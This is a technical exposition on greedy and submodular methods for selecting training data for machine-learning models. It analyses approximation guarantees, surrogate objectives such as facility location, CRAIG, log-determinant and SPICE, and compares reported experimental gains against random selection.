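Elenberg and colleagues extended the lower bound on γ beyond linear regression. Let l(w) be a function of a weight vector w, such as a log-likelihood, and let f(S) be the largest increase in l when only the weights in S can be nonzero. Suppose that l curves downwards at a rate between m and M along every direction that involves few weights. These conditions are called restricted strong concavity and restricted smoothness. Let g be the gradient of l at the best weights for the current set.

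1. Because l curves downwards at a rate of at least m, adding all of S gains at most the sum of gⱼ² over S, divided by 2m.

2. Because l curves downwards at a rate of at most M, adding feature j alone gains at least gⱼ²/(2M).

Dividing the sum of the single gains by the joint gain gives γ ≥ m/M.

### Why features are different from training examples

This proof depends on two facts about feature selection. The model can ignore a feature by setting its weight to zero, so adding a feature never lowers the value. The function l also stays the same as the set grows, and each new feature only gives the optimizer another weight to adjust.

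Adding a training example changes the function that training minimizes. The developer judges the result by another function, such as the loss on held-out data, and training cannot cancel an example that makes that loss worse by setting a weight to zero. A well-behaved training loss therefore does not bound γ for data selection. In the earlier single-weight model, the training loss was a simple parabola, but adding a fifth copy of the same candidate still made the target loss worse.

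Bian and colleagues study a problem closer to data selection, from experimental design, in which each choice adds a measurement. They bound γ and c for an objective that measures how much the chosen measurements reduce uncertainty about a linear model. However, that objective does not depend on the measured outcomes, so it cannot distinguish a correct label from a wrong one.

### A gradient-matching score

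One way to make the theory apply is to give every selected example a weight of its own. In October 2026, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set*, did this for fine-tuning language models. At each training step, their method selects part of a candidate batch and trains on a weighted sum of the selected examples' gradients. The aim is to match the average gradient over the whole data distribution. Since nobody knows that average, they estimate each example's agreement with it from the rest of the batch. The score of a set S is

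G(S) = the maximum over weights w of 2wᵀa − wᵀ(K + λI)w.

Here aⱼ is the average inner product of example j's gradient with the gradients of the other examples in the batch. The matrix K contains the inner products between the selected examples' gradients, and λ penalizes large weights. This problem has the same form as feature selection, with gradients in place of features, so the bound m/M applies.

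Chen and colleagues compared greedy selection with exhaustive search on 40 synthetic batches, choosing 7 of 14 examples in each, which allows only 3,432 possible selections per batch. The worst-case bound was 0.07, but the greedy algorithm averaged 99.99% of the best score and never fell below 99.6%.

This was an easy test because the synthetic gradients were a shared signal plus independent noise. Chen and colleagues prove that under this model an idealized version of the score has exactly diminishing returns. The best set is then the examples with the highest ratio of signal to noise. Real batches may contain groups of examples that interact more strongly. In their actual training runs, Chen and colleagues chose 64 of 128 examples, which leaves far too many possible sets to check exhaustively.

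The percentages also measure the score, not the quality of the trained model. The guarantee covers a version that allows negative weights, but the version used in training forbids them and has no proven guarantee. Allowing negative weights brought the update closer to a reference gradient from held-out data but lowered average accuracy on four tasks by 1.5 points.

### What a loose bound can tell us

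The greedy algorithm can do well even when γ is low. Suppose a pool contains thousands of documents that each add 1, plus the pair A and B, which add 10 together and nothing separately. With a budget of 100, the greedy algorithm never takes A or B and finishes with 100. The best set includes both and is worth 108, so the algorithm reaches 93% of the best value even though γ is zero. In the earlier example with only A, B and C and a budget of two, γ was also zero, but the algorithm reached 10%.

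The difference is how much of the best set's value comes from the complementary pair. γ does not measure this, because it is a minimum over all possible sets, including those that matter little to the result. The proof needs the inequality only for members of the best set that the algorithm has not yet chosen, so a complementary pair outside the best set need not weaken the guarantee.

Good results from the greedy algorithm on small problems do not prove that γ is high. To expect similar results on a larger pool, one needs a reason to think that complementary groups are no more important there.

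### An additive guarantee for mixtures

Zhang and colleagues prove a different kind of guarantee for Mixture-then-Select, which chooses the domain mixture before the individual examples. Instead of guaranteeing a fraction of the best value, they limit how far the result can fall below it. If S* is the best set of m examples, the shortfall is at most

Σ β_d · n_d · v + δ · m · v + R + 2E.

The sum runs over the domains, n_d is the number of examples in S* from domain d, and v is the largest value of any single example. The constant β_d measures how irregular the pairwise interactions are within domain d, and δ measures how irregular they are between domains. R allows for estimation error, and E allows for interactions among three or more examples.

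The theorem assumes that these higher-order interactions shrink quickly as the group grows, that one mixture is strictly best, and that the method predicts the value of every mixture accurately enough to identify the best one. Zhang and colleagues also list monotonicity as an assumption, but the proof for examples that count equally toward the budget does not use it, because it compares two sets of the same size.

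The shortfall grows in proportion to m, although the number of pairs grows roughly with m². This follows from comparing Mixture-then-Select's set with S*:

1. Both sets take the same number of examples from each domain, because the method has found the best mixture.

2. Within each domain, the method takes the examples with the highest single values, so it loses nothing on those.

3. The average interaction between two domains, or within one, contributes equally to both sets, because that contribution depends only on the numbers taken.

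4. Only each pair's deviation from the average remains. If Φ is the matrix of these deviations and x is a vector with a 1 for each selected example and 0 elsewhere, their sum over all pairs is ½xᵀΦx. The squared length of x is m, so the sum is at most ½m times the largest factor by which Φ can stretch a vector.

That stretching factor is called the operator norm, and it gives β_d and δ. The pool size does not appear in the formula, but the norm can grow with the pool. For example, if the deviations were independent random numbers of a fixed typical size, the norm would grow with the square root of the number of examples. Zhang and colleagues construct cases where the loss is at least half of what the interaction terms allow, so a loss that grows in proportion to m is unavoidable for this kind of method.

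They write that "the constants are pessimistic" and that the bound describes scaling instead of predicting the actual shortfall. Their measured inputs for 1,000 examples give interaction terms of about 25, while training on the 1,000 examples the method chose from the pool of 50,000 gave an improvement of only 0.694. Their table reports these terms as 25v, or 0.5, but their allowance for estimation error adds another 0.74, and the total of 1.24 is still too large for the bound to be useful. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about the selections in their experiments.

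### When more data can do harm

All the greedy guarantees so far require a monotone function. Without monotonicity, the greedy algorithm can fail even if returns always diminish. Suppose document V is worth 2, but training on it cancels the benefit of everything else, so any set containing V is worth 2. Thousands of other documents each add 1 as long as V is absent. With a budget of 100, the greedy algorithm takes V first and stays at 2, while 100 of the other documents are together worth 100.

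Randomization protects against this kind of trap. At each step, Buchbinder and colleagues' random greedy algorithm finds the k candidates with the largest gains and picks one at random. In this example, it has a 1% chance of picking V first and at most a 1% chance of picking it second. Once the algorithm has picked two other candidates, V's gain is zero and V is no longer among the top k. The algorithm therefore reaches 100 at least 98% of the time.

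For any non-negative submodular function, monotone or not, this algorithm reaches at least 1/e (about 37%) of the best value on average. In 2017, Elenberg and colleagues reported 38.5% as the best guarantee for a randomized algorithm and 1/e for a deterministic one. These results require diminishing returns, but Zhang and colleagues found violations of both diminishing returns and monotonicity in experiments on instruction data.

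### Estimating γ by retraining

Zhang and colleagues' pilot gives a rough indication of γ for actual training. They prove that γ is at least 2/(2 + β) for a function with only pairwise interactions, provided that an example's positive interactions with the others being added never total more than β times its current gain. For Qwen3-8B they measured a β of 1.32, with a standard deviation of 0.60 over four seeds, which would make γ at least 0.60 and the guarantee 45%. However, they compared the interactions with each example's value on its own rather than its current gain, which can shrink as the set grows. They therefore call 0.60 a diagnostic rather than a certified bound.

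A more direct estimate could use the greedy algorithm's own training runs. Bian and colleagues show that the guarantee depends on the ratio only at the sets the algorithm passes through. At each of these sets, the algorithm has already measured every candidate's separate gain, so checking one group S takes only one more evaluation, of the current set together with S. Choosing 10 examples from 1,000 takes 9,955 evaluations, and checking 100 random groups at each of the ten steps would add 1,000.

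Noise would multiply that number. The sum of ten gains subtracts the value of the current set ten times, so any error in that value counts ten times. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, one run per set gives the sum a standard deviation of more than 10 points. Reducing this to half a point would take about 80 runs for each evaluation and 800 for each current set, a total of roughly 880,000. These would take about 22 days at the speed of Ilyas and colleagues' experiments with small image classifiers, and would be infeasible for a large language model.

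Even exact measurements of these groups could not prove that γ is high, because there are more than 10²³ ways to choose ten examples from 1,000, and the smallest ratio in a sample is only an upper bound on γ. Elenberg and colleagues point out that a single element can also change γ drastically. In the pool with thousands of documents worth 1 each, removing A raises γ from 0 to 1, but a random group of ten would almost never contain both A and B.

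## Objectives built to have diminishing returns

Researchers who want the 63% guarantee for training data usually optimise a surrogate objective instead of the trained model's behaviour. The surrogate is a function of the chosen examples that has diminishing returns by construction and that they can compute without training on each subset. The greedy theorem then holds exactly, but only for the surrogate.

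### Facility location

The facility location function takes its name from the problem of placing warehouses near customers. Let sᵢⱼ ≥ 0 be the similarity between pool items i and j. For a chosen set S, the function adds up each pool item's similarity to its most similar chosen item:

F(S) = Σᵢ max sᵢⱼ, with the maximum over j in S.

Suppose a pool has three algebra documents (A, B and C) and two cooking documents (D and E). Each document has similarity 1 to itself. The similarity is 0.8 between A and B and between A and C, 0.6 between B and C, 0.5 between D and E, and 0.1 between any algebra document and any cooking document.

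| Document | Value alone | Gain after A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.8 | |
| B | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| C | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| D | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| E | 1.8 | 1.3 |

With a budget of two, top-k selection picks A and another algebra document, for a value of 3.0, while the greedy algorithm picks A and a cooking document, for a value of 4.1.

Adding an item v to the chosen set increases a pool item i's contribution to F only if v is more similar to i than every item already chosen. The gain is v's similarity to i minus the highest similarity between i and any item already chosen. That highest similarity never falls as the set grows, so the gain from adding v never increases. F sums these contributions over all pool items, so it has diminishing returns too. If every similarity is 0 or 1, F is a coverage function.

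F does not measure quality. If all three algebra documents contained the same mistake, A would still be the first pick.

### Covering gradients

Mirzasoleiman, Bilmes and Leskovec (2019), in *Coresets for Data-efficient Training of Machine Learning Models*, derived a facility location function from the training process. Their method, CRAIG, searches for a small weighted subset whose gradients add up to nearly the same total as those of the whole pool. Training on the subset should then take nearly the same steps as training on the pool.

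1. Assign each pool example to one chosen example, and give each chosen example a weight equal to the number of examples assigned to it.

2. By the triangle inequality, the error in the total gradient is at most the sum of the distances between each example's gradient and that of the chosen example it belongs to.

3. This sum is smallest when each example belongs to the chosen example with the nearest gradient.

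4. Gradients change during training, so let dᵢⱼ be the largest distance between the gradients of i and j at any parameters that training might reach. The error is then never more than L(S) = Σᵢ min dᵢⱼ, with the minimum over j in S.

For example, gradients of 1, 2 and 9 add up to 12. If we choose 2 and 9 and count 2 twice, the total is 13. The error of 1 equals the bound.

A small L means good coverage, so the amount by which a set lowers L is a facility location function. For logistic regression and several other convex models, if two examples have the same label, the distance between their features bounds the distance between their gradients. CRAIG can therefore compute its bounds once, before training.

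For some models, this surrogate also limits how far the result of training on the subset can be from the full-data solution. If the loss is smooth and curves upwards at a rate of at least μ in every direction, and the gradient error is at most ε, then training on the subset with shrinking step sizes approaches a point within 2ε/μ of that solution. Neural networks do not meet these conditions. In experiments, CRAIG reached practically the same loss and accuracy as training on the full data, up to six times faster for logistic regression and three times faster for neural networks.

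The 63% guarantee applies to the reduction in L, not to L itself. If L starts at 100 and the best subset lowers it to 1, the greedy algorithm may leave it at 37. Mirzasoleiman and colleagues instead set a maximum error and look for the smallest subset that meets it, a problem with a different greedy guarantee. CRAIG is also designed to reproduce the model that the whole pool would produce, which is the wrong goal if a good subset would train a better model, as 1,000 well-chosen examples did in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues.

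### The log-determinant of Fisher information

Another surrogate rewards examples whose gradients point in new directions. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on example i. The sum of the matrices gᵢgᵢᵀ over a set S is its empirical Fisher information, which measures how strongly the examples constrain the model's parameters in each direction. The surrogate is

F(S) = log det(I + α Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ),

where I is the identity matrix and α is a positive constant. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SPICE*, give a short proof that its returns diminish. Let M be the matrix inside the determinant for the current set. Adding an example with gradient g then gains

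log(1 + α gᵀM⁻¹g).

More examples can only make M larger in every direction, which makes M⁻¹ smaller, so the gain falls or stays the same, but it is never negative.

With α = 1, adding an example with gradient (3, 0) to the empty set increases the objective by ln 10 ≈ 2.30. Once it is selected, a second copy would add only 0.64, while an example with gradient (0, 2) would add 1.61.

An example with gradient (−3, 0) also gains 0.64 after the first one, because g and −g produce the same matrix. But unlike a second copy, it cancels the first example's gradient during training. A correctly labelled example and a mislabelled copy can cancel in this way, yet the log-determinant assigns them the same value.

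### Two classifiers with a submodular training objective

For two simple classifiers, no stand-in is necessary. In *Submodularity in Data Subset Selection and Active Learning*, Wei, Iyer and Bilmes (2015) studied the probability that a classifier trained on a subset S assigns to the whole pool.

A naive Bayes classifier treats an example's features as independent once its class is known, and it learns by counting. Suppose S contains k examples. Let n be the number of them in class y, and let nⱼ be the number of those that share the value of feature j with a given pool example of class y. The classifier estimates the class's probability as n/k and each feature value's probability as nⱼ/n. With d features, the log-likelihood of the pool example is therefore

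log(n/k) + Σ log(nⱼ/n) = Σ log nⱼ − (d − 1) · log n − log k.

The terms log nⱼ have diminishing returns, since raising a count from 1 to 2 adds 0.69 and raising it from 2 to 3 adds 0.41. The term −(d − 1) · log n has increasing returns because of its minus sign. To avoid this, Wei, Iyer and Bilmes fix in advance how many examples S takes from each class, in proportion to the class sizes in the pool. The last two terms are then constants, and the rest of the objective is monotone and submodular. In practice, one also adds a small constant to every count because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

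A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new example the label of the closest training example. It has no natural likelihood, so Wei, Iyer and Bilmes define one that decreases as the distance between a pool example and the nearest chosen example of the same class increases. With class counts fixed again, the log-likelihood is a facility location function within each class.

Choices in one class do not affect the value of choices in another, so running the greedy algorithm separately within each class keeps the 63% guarantee for the varying part of the objective, measured from its value for the empty set. For naive Bayes, all four premises hold for a real trained model: counts do not depend on order, marginal gains are easy to compute exactly, and the varying part is monotone and submodular. But the objective measures how well the model fits the pool, not its accuracy on new examples. Neural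 networks also do not learn by counting, so this argument does not cover them.

### What carries over to the trained model

Suppose a surrogate F differs from the true value u by at most δ on every set of k examples. Let G be the set the greedy algorithm selects using F, and let S* be the set with the highest true value.

1. u(G) ≥ F(G) − δ, because the surrogate is off by at most δ on G.

2. F(G) ≥ (1 − 1/e) · F(S*), by the greedy theorem.

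3. F(S*) ≥ u(S*) − δ, because the surrogate is off by at most δ on S*.

Together these give

u(G) ≥ (1 − 1/e) · u(S*) − (2 − 1/e) · δ.

If the best possible value is 100 and δ is 10, the guarantee is about 47. If δ is 39 or more, the guarantee is worthless. The surrogate must be in the same units as u, but multiplying it by a positive constant does not change the greedy picks, so one can use the scale that makes δ smallest.

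The proof uses δ at only two sets, G and S*. Training one model on G measures the error there, but the error at S* can't be measured this way because S* is unknown. The error at G may also be larger than on a typical set, because the algorithm searches for high values of F and so tends to find sets whose value F overestimates.

None of the papers on surrogates discussed here measures δ. Zhang and colleagues came closest when they tested their pairwise formula on sets of three examples, but they reported the average error, while the bound needs the largest error for sets of the size being selected. Their formula also allows complementarity, so it is not submodular.

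A small δ is sufficient for good selection but not necessary. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports that a fitted model can select useful subsets without accurately predicting the value of every subset. Models that were better at identifying interactions also did not always select better data.

Even with a perfect surrogate, the guarantee would be weak in some real problems. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the 1,000 examples chosen by the best method improved the model by 0.694, and 1,000 random examples improved it by 0.549. If 0.694 were the best possible value, the guarantee would be 63% of that, or 0.439, which is worse than random selection. The guarantee would exceed the random result only if the best possible value were at least 0.87.

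One alternative is to measure how training on the data affects a smaller model. *RL-Guided Data Selection for Language Model Finetuning* (Jha, Gupta and Nandi, 2025) groups the data into clusters and uses the validation loss of a 600-million-parameter model to choose clusters for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On a hate-speech dataset, one of its search methods reached 94.0% accuracy with 5% of the data, compared with 83.2% for the full data, but another reached only 50.5%. Validation loss is closer to the behaviour of interest than a similarity score is, but it has not been proven to have diminishing returns, so greedy selection has no guarantee here.

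### SPICE and conflicting gradients

SPICE, the method of Chang and colleagues, starts from the log-determinant and subtracts a penalty for examples that pull against those already chosen. Its score for a candidate is

log-determinant gain − λ · max(0, −cosine),

where the cosine compares the candidate's gradient with the average gradient of the current set. The penalty is zero for a gradient that agrees with the average and λ for one that points the opposite way.

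They selected 10% of 97,500 examples of mathematics, code and general instructions, using gradients from a smaller model. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks after fine-tuning.

| Training data | Qwen2-7B | LLaMA2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 56.4 | 30.8 |
| Random 10% | 55.5 | 30.1 |
| Greedy log-determinant, no penalty, 10% | 55.9 | 30.3 |
| SPICE, 10% | 58.0 | 31.1 |

For Qwen2-7B, about half of SPICE's lead over both random selection and the unpenalized log-determinant comes from one instruction-following test. For LLaMA2-7B, the paper lists an improvement of 1.8 points over training on the full data, but the averages differ by only 0.3.

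The classical guarantee does not cover SPICE's penalized rule. Chang and colleagues prove it only for the log-determinant without the penalty. The total penalty can depend on the order of selection, so the score is not the marginal gain of any set function. Suppose three examples have gradients of 3, −1 and −1 along one direction. If the algorithm picks the example with gradient 3 first, both later picks conflict with the average and the total penalty is 2λ. If it picks that example last, only that pick conflicts and the total is λ.

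A weaker guarantee does follow from the greedy proof. The penalty is never more than λ, so each pick's log-determinant gain is within λ of the largest available. Using this in line 4 of the proof gives

F(Sₖ) ≥ (1 − (1 − 1/k)^k) · (F(S*) − kλ).

SPICE picks 12 examples at a time from groups of 120, with λ = 0.1, so the guarantee is about 65% of the best log-determinant minus 1.2. The guarantee applies to each group separately. The algorithm starts afresh with each group, so near-duplicates in different groups can both get full credit.

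Chang and colleagues' theoretical justification for the penalty is also incomplete. They prove that the log-determinant's gains shrink slowly when the squared inner products between gradients are small. Squaring removes the sign, so agreement weakens the bound as much as conflict. The bound is therefore strongest when gradients are at right angles, but the penalty discourages only opposing ones.

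Their experiments suggest that the greedy algorithm was already maximizing the log-determinant well without the penalty. On 512 examples, they measured a curvature of at most 0.092, which guarantees that the greedy algorithm reaches at least 95% of the best value. If curvature was similarly low in the groups of 120, the penalty could have raised the log-determinant only slightly. Yet removing the penalty lowered benchmark scores, so its benefit probably came from something the log-determinant does not measure.

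### Query-based selection

A developer who wants a particular skill can add relevance to the objective. Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning*, start with a few examples of the target task and maximize

f(S) = Σ r(x) − λ Σ w(x, x′).

The first sum runs over the chosen examples, and r(x) measures how closely x's gradients match those of the target examples. The second runs over ordered pairs of chosen examples, and w(x, x′) is 1 plus the weighted average of the cosine between their gradients over several stages of training. The gain from adding x is r(x) minus 2λ times the sum of its w values with the examples already chosen. Since w is never negative, this gain never increases as the set grows, so f is submodular.

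Adding a redundant example can lower f, so f is not monotone and the 63% guarantee does not apply. Random greedy selection would guarantee 1/e of the best value if f were non-negative, but Zhao and colleagues use the ordinary greedy algorithm and explicitly do not claim that guarantee.

Submodularity also has no effect on what their algorithm selects. The 1 in w lowers every remaining candidate's gain by the same amount, so the algorithm would pick the same examples without it, even though f might then no longer be submodular. Similarly, for any function with only individual values and pairwise interactions, subtracting a large enough constant for every pair makes the function submodular without changing which set of k examples is best. However, the subtraction can make the function negative or non-monotone, so it does not produce a useful guarantee.

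The experiments selected 0.5% of the data, or about 1,350 of 270,000 examples. The table shows average scores on tests of general knowledge, reasoning and multilingual question answering. LESS, a top-k method, also scores examples by how similar their gradients are to the target.

| Model | All data | Random | LESS | Query-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 49.6 | 43.0 | 44.6 | 46.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 57.0 | 54.1 | 55.5 | 57.0 |
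| Llama-3-8B | 68.9 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 67.0 |

The query-based method beat LESS in all nine combinations of model and test. Its lead on the knowledge test with Llama-2-7B grew from 0.9 points when selecting 5% of the data to 2.7 points when selecting 0.5%, as one would expect if redundancy matters more when fewer examples are selected.

The full method also adds as many as ten synthetic examples. Without them, replacing top-k selection with the pairwise objective raised the score from 45.9 to 47.4 in a separate breakdown on the same model and test. Facility location did worse than top-k selection there. After about ten picks, every target example had a close match among the chosen examples, so further candidates added almost nothing and the remaining picks were effectively random.

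### Greedy Information Projection

*Aligning the Query Space* (Dong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines quality and diversity without a separate penalty. Its method, Greedy Information Projection, gives each candidate a quality score and an embedding, a vector that represents its content. After each pick, for every other candidate, it multiplies the picked example's score by the similarity of the two embeddings and subtracts the result from that candidate's score. It then picks the candidate whose remaining score is furthest from zero.

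Suppose three examples score 10, 9 and 6, and the first has similarity 0.95 to the second and 0.1 to the third. After the algorithm picks the first example, the second's score falls to 9 − 9.5 = −0.5 and the third's to 6 − 1 = 5, so it picks the third next.

The ideal objective is the mutual information between the selected embeddings and a set of "query" directions that stand for the quality scores. Dong and colleagues instead measure how much of the query vectors a linear combination of the selected embeddings can reproduce, which is easier to compute. This objective has the same form as choosing features for linear regression, so it does not always have diminishing returns.

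Dong and colleagues prove that each pick reduces the unexplained part of the queries as much as any single pick can, but they do not prove that k picks reach any fraction of the best result. In 100 small random problems with ten candidates, the method averaged at least 87% of the ideal objective's best value for every budget. The test did not measure the performance of a trained model.

For fine-tuning, they scored examples either for quality, using GPT-4o, or only by how representative each one was of the pool. They compared the methods on school mathematics, using three models and four budgets from 2.5% to 20% of the data. Average accuracy was 71.7% with GPT-4o scores, 70.8% with representativeness scores and 69.3% with random selection. Training on all the data gave 74.0%.

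In 20 comparisons with random selection, on mathematics and other tests, the GPT-4o version was significantly better in six and never significantly worse. The standard errors include variation between test questions but not between training runs, so they understate the uncertainty.

On general instructions, the best of four versions of the method beat training on all 52,000 examples in seven of nine combinations of model and test. But 1,000 randomly chosen examples also beat the full data on one of the three tests for all three models, which weakens this evidence.

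### Gains over random selection

The next table compares these methods with random selection in the same experiments. The rows use different tests and budgets, so results are directly comparable only within a row.

| Method | Guarantee for the rule used | Random | Method | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 63% of the surrogate | 0.549 | 0.554 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Log-determinant | 63% of the surrogate | 55.5 | 55.9 | Chang and colleagues |
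| SPICE | none proved by its developers | 55.5 | 58.0 | Chang and colleagues |
| Query-based selection | none | 54.2 | 56.9 | Zhao and colleagues |
| Greedy Information Projection | none | 69.3 | 71.7 | Dong and colleagues |

The two rules with the 63% guarantee barely beat random selection. Facility location's lead of 0.005 is well below that study's variation between seeds of about 0.02. Dong and colleagues also tested FisherSFT, a log-determinant method, on school mathematics. With 2.5% of the data, it scored lower than random selection on both Mistral-7B (33.9% vs. 37.8%) and Qwen3-8B (76.7% vs. 78.3%).

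The larger gains come from tests that the methods' own developers ran, while Zhang and colleagues used facility location only as a baseline for their own method. The difference may also come from the information each method uses. Facility location and the log-determinant measure how varied or representative the chosen examples are, but not whether they teach the skills the model is meant to learn. Query-based selection adds gradients from the target task, and the best version of Greedy Information Projection adds quality ratings.
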